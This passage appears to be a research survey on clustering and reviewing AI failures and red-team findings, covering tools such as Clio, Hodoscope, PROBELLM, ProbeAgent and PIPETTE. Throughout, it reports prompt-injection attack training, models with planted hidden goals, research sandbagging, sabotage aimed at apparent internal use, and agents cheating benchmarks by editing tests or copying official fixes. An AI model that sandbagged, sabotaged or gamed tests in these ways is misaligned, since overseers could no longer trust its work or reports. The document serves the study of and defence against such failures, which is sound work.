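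Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude, got much better results in a test with known topics. It groups conversation summaries with k-means, has a model read a sample from each cluster and name the cluster, and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that people can browse.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages that a model wrote to fit 20 broad categories. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical subjects, it categorized 84% correctly. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the test data, because the model that wrote the conversations tended to avoid writing harmful ones and some of the categories overlapped.

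In this test, Clio formed the small clusters itself, but the researchers then gave it the true list of broad categories and had it assign each cluster to one. A red team looking for unknown failures has no such list. When Clio generated its own categories, the results were mostly sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

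A score of 94% is also weak evidence of how well Clio handles rare harms. The categories had almost 1,000 conversations each on average, and Clio got about 1,170 conversations (6%) wrong. If the collection had included 20 conversations about a rare and serious harm, misclassifying all of them would have lowered the accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Because Clio assigns whole clusters to categories, a rare conversation inside a large cluster gets the same category as the rest of the cluster.

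Tamkin and colleagues also checked parts of the process by hand and found that about 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there. At that rate, a cluster of 500 red-team findings would contain about 15 that did not clearly belong. The cluster names were accurate for 96% of clusters of flagged content, and the inaccurate names were usually too vague about the type of harm. When a summary of a long conversation left something out, it usually kept the more harmful requests.

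Clio's developers say it is "not useful" for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the rule that discards small clusters, but this does not help find a single conversation inside a large cluster.

Later tests of such systems have mostly concerned privacy, where the goal is to keep details hidden rather than find them. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses and other identifying strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, clustered them with k-means, and checked whether the strings appeared in the published cluster summaries. When the summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings revealed at least one. This is a serious privacy failure, but only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (2.8%) appeared. Reading examples from each cluster is therefore a good way to learn that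 something common is present, but it is likely to miss any particular instance.

Mehta then hid every cluster with fewer than 25 conversations. This removed 22 of the 54 clusters but only about 7% of the planted strings, because the strings were common and spread across the collection. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a privacy test of Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. With that minimum, a harm that occurred 40 times could go unreported.

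Stronger privacy protection makes rare failures harder to find. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar system with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single record can change the output much, so it cannot reliably reveal a failure that occurs in only one record.

### Planted behaviours and auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic used planted behaviours to test three AI agents that audit other models. One of them, the breadth-first red-teaming agent, holds hundreds of conversations with the tested model in parallel. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. Because the test used only ten behaviours, the true success rate on similar behaviours could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

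The misses seem to have come from behaviours that were subtle or hard to provoke. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the red-teaming agent had the same difficulties as a second agent, which builds tests for a specified behaviour. In 88% of its runs, the second agent produced a test that could tell a model with the planted behaviour from one without it, and its failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours. It struggled with self-promotion and research sandbagging (deliberately doing poor research), which were subtle, and with a model that wrote code to pass particular tests without solving the general problem, which was hard to elicit.

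Even the seven successes required a lot of human reading, because the red-teaming agent searched broadly and left many potentially concerning transcripts for a person to review. The experiment therefore shows what an automated search can collect for review, but not what people would have found if they had read only a few representative transcripts.

The third agent investigates a single model in depth, and Anthropic tested it on the model with the hidden goal from the earlier experiment. It found the goal in 13% of runs under realistic conditions (VentureBeat gives a range of 10–13%). The agent often fixated on an early idea. The researchers then ran many agents in parallel and collected their findings in an outer loop, which raised the success rate to 42%.

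Repetition alone should produce part of this improvement. If each run independently has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is 1 − 0.87ⁿ. Four runs would give 43%, provided the correct answer could be identified among the wrong ones. Identifying it is the harder part, because it would appear in only one or two runs out of ten. A pooling step that clustered the answers and kept the largest cluster would often discard it.

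These results may not carry over to other models. Anthropic developed the investigator agent on the same hidden-goal model it used for the test, and cautions that planted behaviours may not resemble real ones. A behaviour caused by a standing instruction is also likely to appear in many conversations, while a rare failure might appear in only one.

Anthropic's later test with three sabotaging models was more realistic in one respect, because the models generally misbehaved only during what looked like Anthropic's internal use. An audit that never imitated internal use would probably have missed the sabotage. The test also included two harmless models, so the researchers could count false accusations. However, they had not trained the sabotaging models to hide what they were doing.

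### Known exploits among thousands of agent actions

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, measured how much a person has to read to find a known failure in a large pile. They split the logs of AI agents into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A model summarises each action in two lines and leaves out names that are specific to the project. The program then embeds the summaries, flattens the embeddings into a two-dimensional map and chooses the reading order. Each new pick is the action with the highest

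*w* × *d*

where *d* is the distance on the map to the nearest action already chosen. The weight *w* is higher where the group under review has more actions than the comparison groups, which might be other models on the same tasks. This is farthest-first selection with a preference for behaviour that is typical of one group and unusual elsewhere.

The researchers tested the method on three collections that contained a known form of cheating. In Commit0, agents have to rewrite deleted code, but one model copied the original from the project's history. The tasks in ImpossibleBench cannot be solved honestly, so an agent that edits the tests is cheating. In a run of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, the model iQuest looked up the official fixes. The last four columns show how many actions a reviewer had to read, on average, to reach the first confirmed case.

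| Collection | Actions | Share that were cheating | Hodoscope | HDBSCAN | Farthest-first | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 940 | 17.3% | 1 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 26,375 | 1.1% | 4 | 20 | 149 | 91 |
| iQuest on SWE-bench | 4,006 | 3.3% | 3 | 87 | 40 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. It also revealed a loophole in the Commit0 benchmark that nobody had reported before. After the benchmark's maintainers closed the loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%.

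Plain farthest-first order did worse than random in all three collections, although it had worked very well on compiler crashes. This is likely because the many similar cheating actions sat close together on the map, while farthest-first selection mostly picks isolated items. A rule that is good at finding rare failures can be slow to find common ones, so reviewers who don't know which kind they have should probably use more than one rule.

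Zhong and colleagues used HDBSCAN to cluster only the comparison groups, then ranked the actions under review by how poorly they fitted those clusters. The HDBSCAN column therefore does not show what happens when reviewers read noise points. They also used the right answers to choose the best minimum cluster size for each collection. Even with that advantage, HDBSCAN took three times as long as random order on iQuest.

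Ranking the actions by severity might have failed too, because severity scores are least reliable for kinds of failure that are new to the judge. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of iQuest's searches through the project history, it called the search "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they described the exploit.

Once people have found a failure, they can give a judge examples of it and have the judge look for more. This had mixed results on ImpossibleBench. With the false-positive rate held at 5%, six examples raised the share of cheating that GPT-4.1 caught from 36% to 44%, but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus too narrowly on the patterns in them. A red team that uses a judge to propagate labels should therefore check whether examples help that judge.

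The cheating in these collections was much more common than the failures that worry red teams most. Even ImpossibleBench contained 297 confirmed cases, yet the first 20 picks included only about one of them on average, so a reviewer who misjudged that action would have had to read much further to find another. Zhong and colleagues say that a behaviour found in only one or a few runs may not form a visible cluster. The method also loses much of its advantage if misbehaviour is equally common in every group.

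### A rare failure in a large pile

The most direct test would hide a few serious failures among thousands of milder ones, cluster them all, and measure whether people who read only each cluster's representatives find the serious ones. No published study appears to have done this. The closest experiments either plant common behaviours, leave out the clustering, or measure something else.

*How good are slop vestigators* describes a test that did not use clustering. The researchers gave AI agents the logs of a website that other AI agents had used as a message board, then compared the agents' reports with 38 findings from a human investigation. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5% on a combined score for coverage and summary quality. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4%, partly because it left out things it had found. When the researchers allowed it a longer report, its coverage rose by six percentage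 points. An AI system that selects what to show people can therefore leave out rare failures, even ones it has already found.

People can also read a failure without recognising it. If a share *p* of the records contains a failure and a reader recognises it with probability *s*, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen records is about (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. A reader who recognises every failure can rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence after reading 59 records and finding none. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends about 75 records for human readers, on the cautious assumption that they recognise 80% of failures, and about 120 for automated scanners that recognise half. For a failure rate of 0.1%, a human reader who recognises 80% of failures would need to read more than 3,700 records.

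A red team could measure its own miss rate by planting failures among its findings before clustering them. If it adds 30 serious findings to a run of 10,000 without telling the reviewers, and they find all 30, the team can be 95% confident that the procedure misses at most about 10% of failures like these. Each planted finding should use a different technique, because 30 similar ones would probably form their own cluster and be easy to find. The team should also record which planted findings the reviewers read, to tell whether a miss came from the clustering or from the reader. The result would apply only to the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

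## Clustering real language-model failures, where the causes are unknown

Researchers can't check clusters of ordinary red-team findings against known causes, as they can with planted failures. Instead, they usually ask whether people can make sense of the groups, and a few also check whether a suspected cause produces the same failure again. A clustering can pass both tests and still miss failure modes.

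### Early maps of attacks

Perez and colleagues clustered the 18,444 questions that had drawn offensive replies from their chatbot. They ran k-means on the questions' averaged word embeddings to form 100 clusters, averaging about 184 questions each, and read examples to learn why the chatbot failed. One cluster contained questions such as what the chatbot would steal if it could escape, or what it would do with a day without rules. The chatbot accepted the premise, so the researchers suggested adding training examples in which a speaker rejects such a premise.

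Another cluster shows the weakness of averaged word vectors. It includes questions about the chatbot's favourite song lyric, its favourite curse word, its favourite thing about the user's body and its favourite object to throw at older kids. These questions don't have much in common except the word "favourite", so a reviewer who read only the one about song lyrics would learn little about the others. K-means also tends to merge small groups of failures into larger ones, which makes it hard to follow the paper's advice to examine the small groups.

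The replies revealed more about causes. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 noun phrases most likely to appear in offensive replies. One was "this joke", which introduced a joke about dyslexic people. The joke occurs 546 times in the model's training data, and a developer could delete it from there. The chatbot told it in answer to questions as different as when it last laughed and what it was proud of learning, so clustering the questions would probably have put these replies in different clusters.

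Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, mapped 38,961 attacks written by 324 paid workers. They took an embedding of each conversation from inside a language model and reduced the embeddings to two dimensions. They coloured each point by the attacker's own rating of the attack's success and labelled the groups by hand. Some groups were obvious, such as attempts to elicit discriminatory remarks, but they also found a small group of subtle attempts to elicit misinformation and another group about animal abuse.

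One group consisted of 916 attempts to obtain personal information. Some of the addresses in the replies were invented, but the researchers could not easily check other details, such as social security numbers. A reviewer who read three invented addresses and dismissed the whole group would be wrong if even one of the social security numbers was real.

Reviewers also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Three reviewers rated the attack's success in 1,000 of the conversations, which the attackers had also rated. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reducing the five-point ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49. With agreement this low, the label propagated to a whole cluster could depend on who read its representative.

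### Combining the question with the harm in the reply

Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, a paper from the GEM workshop on language generation, looked for groups of similar questions that draw harmful replies. They put adversarial questions to five models, and a ranking model scored each reply from 0 (most harmful) to 1 (harmless). They compared four methods:

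- **Cluster, then filter.** Cluster all the questions by meaning, then keep the clusters whose median reply is harmful.
- **Filter, then cluster.** Remove the questions that drew harmless replies, then cluster the rest.
- **Fused distance.** Add the two replies' scores, multiplied by 0.1, to the distance between two questions. This pushes questions with harmless replies away from everything else.
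- **Homogeneity-preserving clustering.** Merge the closest clusters step by step, but refuse any merger that would mix very different scores.

Kour and colleagues point out that the first method can miss a small group of harmful replies inside a larger, mostly harmless cluster. Red teams normally use the second method, because they cluster only findings. With that method, a subject can look like a weak spot even if the model resisted most of the attacks involving that subject.

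The fourth method deals directly with rare, severe findings in mild clusters. It allows clusters *A* and *B*, with *a* and *b* members, to merge only if

(*a* + *b*) Var(*A* ∪ *B*) − *a* Var(*A*) − *b* Var(*B*) < 0.01

where Var is the variance of the harmlessness scores. If a single question is about to join a cluster of 100, the left side is roughly the squared difference between its score and the cluster's average. The rule therefore keeps out any question whose score differs from the average by more than about 0.1. As long as the ranking model recognises the danger, a dangerous finding can't disappear into a mild cluster.

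But the algorithm discards every cluster with fewer than ten members, so it would separate a lone dangerous finding from the mild ones and then discard it. A red team using this method would need to review the discarded clusters.

The table shows the harmlessness of the five worst clusters that each method found, where a lower score means more harmful replies.

| Tested model | Cluster, then filter | Filter, then cluster | Fused distance | Homogeneity-preserving |
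|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpt-instruct | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| flan-ul2 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| gpt-neoxt | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| falcon | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| llama-2 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

This comparison favours the last two methods because they form clusters from the same scores used to grade the result. Kour and colleagues also compared the clusters with seven harm labels, such as violence and deception. The homogeneity-preserving method matched the labels best for four of the five models, but the match was weak, scoring 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

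### Describing the error before clustering

A single score measures how bad a reply is but does not identify what went wrong. PROBELLM, by Huang and colleagues, adds that information by searching for a model's wrong answers and sorting them into failure modes. It starts with questions from five standard benchmarks, then writes some on new subjects and some that vary earlier ones, concentrating on areas where the tested model has been failing. A model with web search and a Python interpreter works out the correct answer to each question, and a judge compares it with the tested model's answer.

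PROBELLM has a language model compare each wrong answer with the correct one and describe the error. It joins this description to the question, embeds the combined text and clusters the embeddings with HDBSCAN. Embedding the question alone would group the failures by subject. Two questions about designing a database would be close together even if the tested model misread one and made a logical mistake in the other.

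Another model then names each cluster's failure mode from a small set of examples, including about three failures from the centre, which show the typical error, and several from the boundary. Each boundary failure comes with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The naming model reads small clusters in full.

The correct answers help to show where a failure mode ends. If the central failures in a cluster all involve long calculations with 32-bit numbers, a reviewer can't tell from them whether the tested model is bad at all 32-bit arithmetic or only at calculations with many steps. A shorter 32-bit calculation that the model got right would suggest the second explanation. Red teams could do the same by showing reviewers a successful attack next to a very similar one that the model resisted, but they would have to keep failed attacks as well as findings.

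One cluster concerned database design. In one example, the tested model made a separate table for authors but also stored the author's name in the table of books, so correcting a name would mean changing it in two places. A developer could test for this specific mistake, but would not have learned of it from a label such as "database questions".

Other researchers compare different parts of the record. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) clusters the requests and the tactics of successful attacks separately. In one run against Llama-3-70B, with a minimum cluster size of 15, this produced 14 groups of topics and nine groups of tactics, including role-play and obfuscation. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) clusters the harmful replies, which suits a study of how chatbots respond to people in crisis.

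*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), which reviews a competition for AI agents, clusters failures using only their assigned titles. The paper acknowledges that titles may omit context and that the result is sensitive to the distance threshold and the embedding model.

### How well PROBELLM's clusters hold up

Huang and colleagues checked the clusters with an intruder test. Five annotators each saw five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, and had to pick out the odd one. They were right 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also rated the descriptions of the failure modes, which averaged 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness, 4.4 for specificity and 4.5 for usefulness.

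This is good evidence that people find the clusters meaningful, but weaker evidence that each cluster has one cause. The annotators could often have picked the intruder by subject, because the embedding includes the question and some clusters were about narrow subjects such as a particular kind of spectroscopy. The test is also poor at detecting a minority with a different cause. If 10% of a cluster's members are in such a minority, there is a 66% chance that none of the four examples comes from it.

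The intruder test also covers only failures that ended up in a cluster. For the five models with published figures, HDBSCAN labelled between 32% and 51% of the failures as noise. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 150 failures fell into 11 clusters and roughly as many fell into none. Huang and colleagues treat a low noise rate as a sign of cleaner results. For Llama 3.1, PROBELLM's noise rate was 37%, compared with 61% and 77% for two earlier methods. A reviewer looking for rare failures, though, would look first at the failures labelled as noise.

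The researchers then tried five values for each of two HDBSCAN settings. For every pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination of settings, they calculated the share of all combinations that put the pair together. The averages for four models ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. Huang and colleagues call this consistently high, but an average of 0.55 means that, under 45% of the combinations, a typical pair was in different clusters or had at least one failure labelled as noise. A small change in the settings could therefore give a reviewer who reads a few members of each cluster quite different clusters, and lead to different verdicts.

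The number of clusters is also hard to interpret. Models with higher error rates had more clusters (a correlation of 0.86), which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways. That may be true, but every model answered the same number of questions, so HDBSCAN also had more failures to group for weaker models. More failures would tend to produce more clusters even if they were no more varied.

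PROBELLM works only on questions with checkable answers. Human annotators agreed with all of the judge's decisions in a sample, which is far better than the agreement among Ganguli and colleagues' raters. A red team can't expect such high agreement, because a request for help with a scam has no reference answer to compare the reply with. The error description would depend on a judge's opinion of what the model should have done, and any mistake in that opinion would carry over into the embedding. Huang and colleagues leave open-ended questions to future work.

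### Testing a proposed cause

In the crash studies, a developer could confirm a cause by fixing it and seeing which crashes stopped. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PROBELLM for AI agents, tests a suspected cause by recreating it in new tasks and checking whether the failure returns.

Suppose an agent adds up some figures but never saves the report it was asked for. A language model reads the record and explains what the agent did or failed to do, when, under what condition, and what would have fixed the error. ProbeAgent then builds new tasks with the same condition but different details, such as a database query instead of a spreadsheet. If there are at least three new tasks and the same error appears in at least two-thirds of them, ProbeAgent treats it as a recurring error of the agent. If the error never appears, the original failure was probably specific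 to its task.

This shows that an agent repeats a mistake, but it doesn't prove that the proposed condition causes it. ProbeAgent does not run matching tasks without the condition, and it counts an error as present in a task if the error occurs in any attempt. Suppose an agent forgets to save its work in 30% of attempts at any task. With three attempts at each of three new tasks, the error would meet the two-thirds rule about 73% of the time, whatever the proposed condition was.

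*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) tests a suspected cause of reasoning errors by adding it to problems that the model had solved and removing it from problems that the model had got wrong. If the model starts failing on the first set and stops failing on the second, the suspected cause probably matters. In one group of maths problems, calculating areas had the largest effect. A red team could likewise remove the suspected trick from a successful attack and see whether the model then refuses.

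ProbeAgent groups failures by their explanations rather than by their tasks. All the explanations describe agents failing, so their embeddings start out similar, and the system subtracts the average embedding to bring out the differences. A language model decides whether unclear pairs belong together. To prevent chains, in which each failure resembles the next but the first and last have little in common, the system requires the members of a group to be more similar to each other on average than any of them is to any outsider. A group stays unresolved unless its description fits every member and none of the most similar failures outside it.

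These rules produced 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures, so reading one example per description would mean reading 43% of the collection. When groups have to share a specific cause, clustering may save much less reading than in the earlier example, where 10,000 findings formed 100 clusters. But these failures came from 22 combinations of models and software, and failures from a run against a single model might be more repetitive.

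Annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions that ProbeAgent had assigned to failures and rejected 83.3% of similar descriptions that did not apply. They were convinced by one wrong description in six, so people can evidently believe a plausible but wrong account of a failure's cause.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail them. It uses the results of 18 models on 1,253 benchmark tasks that at least one leading model had failed. When HDBSCAN clustered embeddings of the text alone, it labeled 45.2% of the tasks as noise, and only 40% of the clusters included more than one benchmark. When the embeddings relied mostly on the pattern of passes and failures, the noise fell to 3.0%, and 86.7% of the clusters included more than one benchmark.

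Red-teamers could copy this by running each successful attack against several models. Two attacks that work on exactly the same models may well exploit the same weakness, even if they look unrelated. But when every model fails, the pattern doesn't help identify the cause. In Saban's collection of longer conversations, the largest cluster contained 162 of the 363 items, and all five models failed on essentially all of them, so these items may have only their difficulty in common. In the 18-model data, more than half of the results were missing and Saban filled them in with averages, which also makes tasks look more alike.

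The same approach did expose a faulty judge. For one class of attacks on agents, the success rate according to a language-model judge differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the rate at which the attacks actually ran. These attacks formed their own cluster, so a person who checked a few of them against the actual results could have noticed the problem.

### Reading, sorting and rereading

People can also write the categories themselves and leave most of the sorting to a model. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, used this approach to study why language models make mistakes when they help security analysts. Their procedure is a loop:

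1. People read a small random sample of failures and write a list of failure modes.
2. A language model assigns each remaining failure to a mode on the list or to "other".
3. People read everything under "other" and add any new modes they find.
4. The model sorts again with the longer list. The loop ends when people find nothing new under "other".

Four models then label each failure twice, and each sees the others' first answers before giving its second. A person decides if the models disagree or the answers change between rounds, which happened in fewer than 1.8% of cases. The final list has 15 failure modes, such as relying on outdated reports or treating two things as related because a document mentions both.

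Meng and colleagues evaluated the procedure by comparing the share of failures in each mode with the share that human annotators found. The table gives the average difference across the 15 modes.

| Method | Average difference from human shares (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| K-means on embeddings | 5.4 |
| Topic modelling (grouping by words that occur together) | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 alone | 3.8 |
| Debate among several models | 2.2 |
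| Gemini alone | 1.6 |
| Full procedure without the final human check | 1.0 |
| Full procedure | 0.6 |

K-means did worst, partly because it made the modes look too equal in size. Human annotators put the rarest mode at 1.7% of failures, while k-means put it at 5.2%. This result supports having people write the categories and a model apply them. But matching shares do not show that the individual labels are right, because swapping ten failures in one mode with ten in another would leave the shares unchanged.

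### When nothing new appears under "other"

The loop's stopping rule gives reviewers a clear point at which to stop reading, but it works only if the model puts failures that don't fit the list in "other". If it puts a rare failure in an existing mode instead, no person reads that failure and the loop ends without accounting for it.

Suppose the model sends a finding from a new failure mode to "other" one time in five. If the new mode has one finding, the reviewers have a 20% chance of seeing it. With five findings, the chance that they see at least one is 67% if the model's mistakes are independent. But if all five look like the same familiar mode, the model may well misplace them all, and the chance stays close to 20%.

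The instructions can make this worse. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) describes a system for improving prompts that instructs its sorting model to prefer existing clusters and to create a new one only when none describes the failure properly. This keeps the list usefully short for improving prompts, but in a red-team review it would leave little under "other" even if the list was incomplete.

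New failures also end up in existing categories when those categories are broad. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) groups 700 descriptions of failures by teams of AI agents into 16 clusters. To prevent vague labels, it requires each name to describe observable behaviour, such as moving before confirming the layout. Without this rule, the naming model might have called every coordination problem "verification". Narrow names should make a sorting model more likely to use "other" when a failure doesn't fit.

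People seem willing to use "other" as a tag. When Ganguli and colleagues gave their reviewers 20 topic tags for a sample of the attacks, "Other" was a common choice, and the researchers concluded that a fixed list was unlikely to be complete. If a model applies a similar list and rarely chooses "other", reviewers should suspect that it is underusing the tag before they conclude that the list covers the attacks.

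Red-teamers can test this before relying on the stopping rule by removing one known failure mode from the list, having the model sort again, and counting how many of that mode's findings go to "other". If only 10 out of 40 do, the model is assigning most unfamiliar failures to modes already on the list. Repeating the test with several modes would give a rough idea of how much the loop misses, though unknown modes may be harder to recognise than known ones. Reading a random sample from each named mode would also catch some misplaced findings.

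Meng and colleagues apply a similar stopping rule earlier, when they collect the failures. They rank the models' answers by similarity to a reference answer and divide them into bands of 5%. People label a few answers in each band, and a program uses the scores of those answers to label most of the others. The search stops when a band adds no new failure modes and the mix of modes has stopped changing. With this method, people read less than 1.5% of the answers, but the collection misses any rare failure that occurs only in a later band.

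### Failure modes that nobody named

Repeating a study on different samples gives some idea of how incomplete a single list of failure modes is. Yang ran the search for failure modes on random subsets of 5 to 40 problems and compared the resulting lists. The average overlap, defined as the number of modes on both lists divided by the number on either, ranged from 0.59 to 1. Two lists of five modes that share four would score 0.67, so a score near 0.59 means that at least one mode in five changed with the sample. Using more problems did not reliably increase the overlap, which for algebra was 0.59 with both five problems and 40.

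Some failure modes are missing from the data because nobody tried the attack, so clustering cannot find them. The models that Ganguli and colleagues tested had learned from Python code, but none of the 38,961 attacks asked for malicious software. The published collection also had no role-play attacks, in which a user asks the model to act as a malevolent character, although the researchers found such attacks in their own informal testing.

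For modes that do occur in the collection, two independent reviews can give a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one team names 20 failure modes, another names 25, and 15 appear on both lists. The second team found 15 of the first team's 20, or 75%. If its 25 modes are also 75% of all the modes, there are about 33 in total. The two teams together have named 30, so both missed about three. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will find common modes more easily than rare ones. If both teams start from the same clusters, they are also likely to miss the same modes, so at least one of them should read findings chosen at random.

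## Experiments on whether new wording means a new attack

Rewording an attack can change its embedding a lot without changing how the attack works. Several experiments in 2026 therefore measured how many different techniques a collection of attacks contains, and one tested whether a larger collection makes a model safer.

### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Developers often train attacking models by reinforcement learning, which makes an output more likely if it earns a high reward. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe the usual method. The attacker writes a group of candidate attacks for one task, and each candidate earns a reward *r* of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then uses the candidate's advantage

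*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Candidates with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose 15 of 16 candidates succeed with a familiar technique and the last one tries a new one. If the new technique fails, its advantage is about −3.9, so training pushes the attacker strongly away from it. If it works, all 16 rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so training doesn't reinforce it.

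Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in three runs in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava calculated the average embedding distance *d* between attacks on the same request and compared it with the untrained attacker's:

retention = Σ *d*(trained) / Σ *d*(untrained)

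where both sums run over the requests. After 24 updates, the runs had retained 63%, 61% and 63% of the original spread. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

Part of the loss came from longer attacks, which tend to lie closer together in the embedding. Among attacks of similar length, retention was 68–72%. Tava looked at intermediate results before deciding when to stop, which may exaggerate the decline.

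Only 13–21% of the final attacks counted as near-duplicates (cosine similarity above 0.95), so removing them would not have solved the problem. Tava also sorted successful attacks into seven broad families of technique. One family accounted for none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes but 63% of 5,616 successes late in training.

However, the runs ended with very different mixes of attack families. The largest family accounted for 79% of successes in the first run and 32% in the third, although both runs lost almost the same share of their embedding spread. A fall in spread shows that attacks have become more alike, but not whether they rely on one technique or four. The family labels are rough because they come from the same embedding model and no person checked them.

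Comparing full texts is unreliable partly because much of an attack's text concerns the task. He et al. point out that details such as email addresses and account numbers can dominate the comparison, so two attacks that use the same technique on different accounts may look unrelated. One tool passed a full-text variety check of this kind by changing capitalisation. Another tool, PISmith, rewards unpredictable word choice but reduces that reward once its attacks succeed often enough.

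OpenAI lists variety among its goals for GPT-Red. It trained GPT-Red against a diverse population of defenders so that GPT-Red would learn to probe each model's weaknesses and not overfit to one defender's quirks.

### Retraining on a larger collection of attacks

He et al. tested whether more successful attacks make better training data. They ran PISmith and another published tool, RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks in which an AI agent reads outside data. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

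The researchers retrained a separate copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods absent from the training data. Under the strongest method, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection followed the attacker's instructions on 47.5% of 40 test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second way of retraining. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attack, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to copy recorded correct actions. They also tested a collection from PIPETTE's own attacker, which earns extra reward for new techniques. The table gives the number of hijacked tasks out of 40 under the strongest unseen attack.

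| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection was larger than RL-Hammer's for both models, but retraining on it produced the less robust agent in three of the four setups. This evidence is modest because only one of the gaps between the two tools is larger than two tasks, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two results were independent samples. The retraining method mattered more than the choice between these two collections. Retraining on the same 7,132 attacks left 19 tasks vulnerable with reinforcement learning and five with supervised fine-tuning.

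The 40 test tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because He and colleagues chose ones on which simple attacks had already worked against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often an ordinary task would go wrong.

PIPETTE's attacker found the most attacks (8,299 against Qwen3-4B), and its collection produced the most robust agent in every setup, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. He et al. think variety explains much of the difference, but they acknowledge that the collections also differ in size and sampling, and that they have not shown that narrow coverage is the only cause.

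An earlier experiment by the same team also had mixed results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retrained Qwen3-4B on fixed attacks plus generated ones that clustered around two templates. The average success rate over all the unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Repetitive training data can therefore help overall without fixing a particular weakness.

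### Describing an attack by its components

To reward new techniques, PIPETTE needs a way to compare techniques without comparing wording. A language model first reads each successful attack and explains how it redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task. PIPETTE embeds these explanations and looks for a small set of components that can be combined to rebuild them all. This is called dictionary learning, and it minimises

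½‖*X* − *D*Γ‖² + α Σ|Γ|

Each column of *X* is the embedding of one explanation, each column of *D* is a component, and Γ holds the weights for combining the components. The first term measures how badly the combinations fit the explanations. The second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so each explanation uses only a few components. The user sets α to balance the two terms.

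Suppose an embedding had only three numbers and the dictionary had two components, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). An attack whose explanation has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0) is fully described as a mixture of the two. An attack at (0.6, 0, 0.8) uses the first component, but the remaining (0, 0, 0.8) is unexplained and may indicate a new technique. Ordinary clustering would have to put the mixed attack in a single group.

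The leftover distance alone is not reliable enough, because a loosely related component can account for part of a new technique. PIPETTE therefore shows another language model the written descriptions of the five components with the largest weights, and the model grades from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the attack. This grade, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is the explainability score. An attack's novelty is one minus this score, and PIPETTE rewards novelty only if the attack works.

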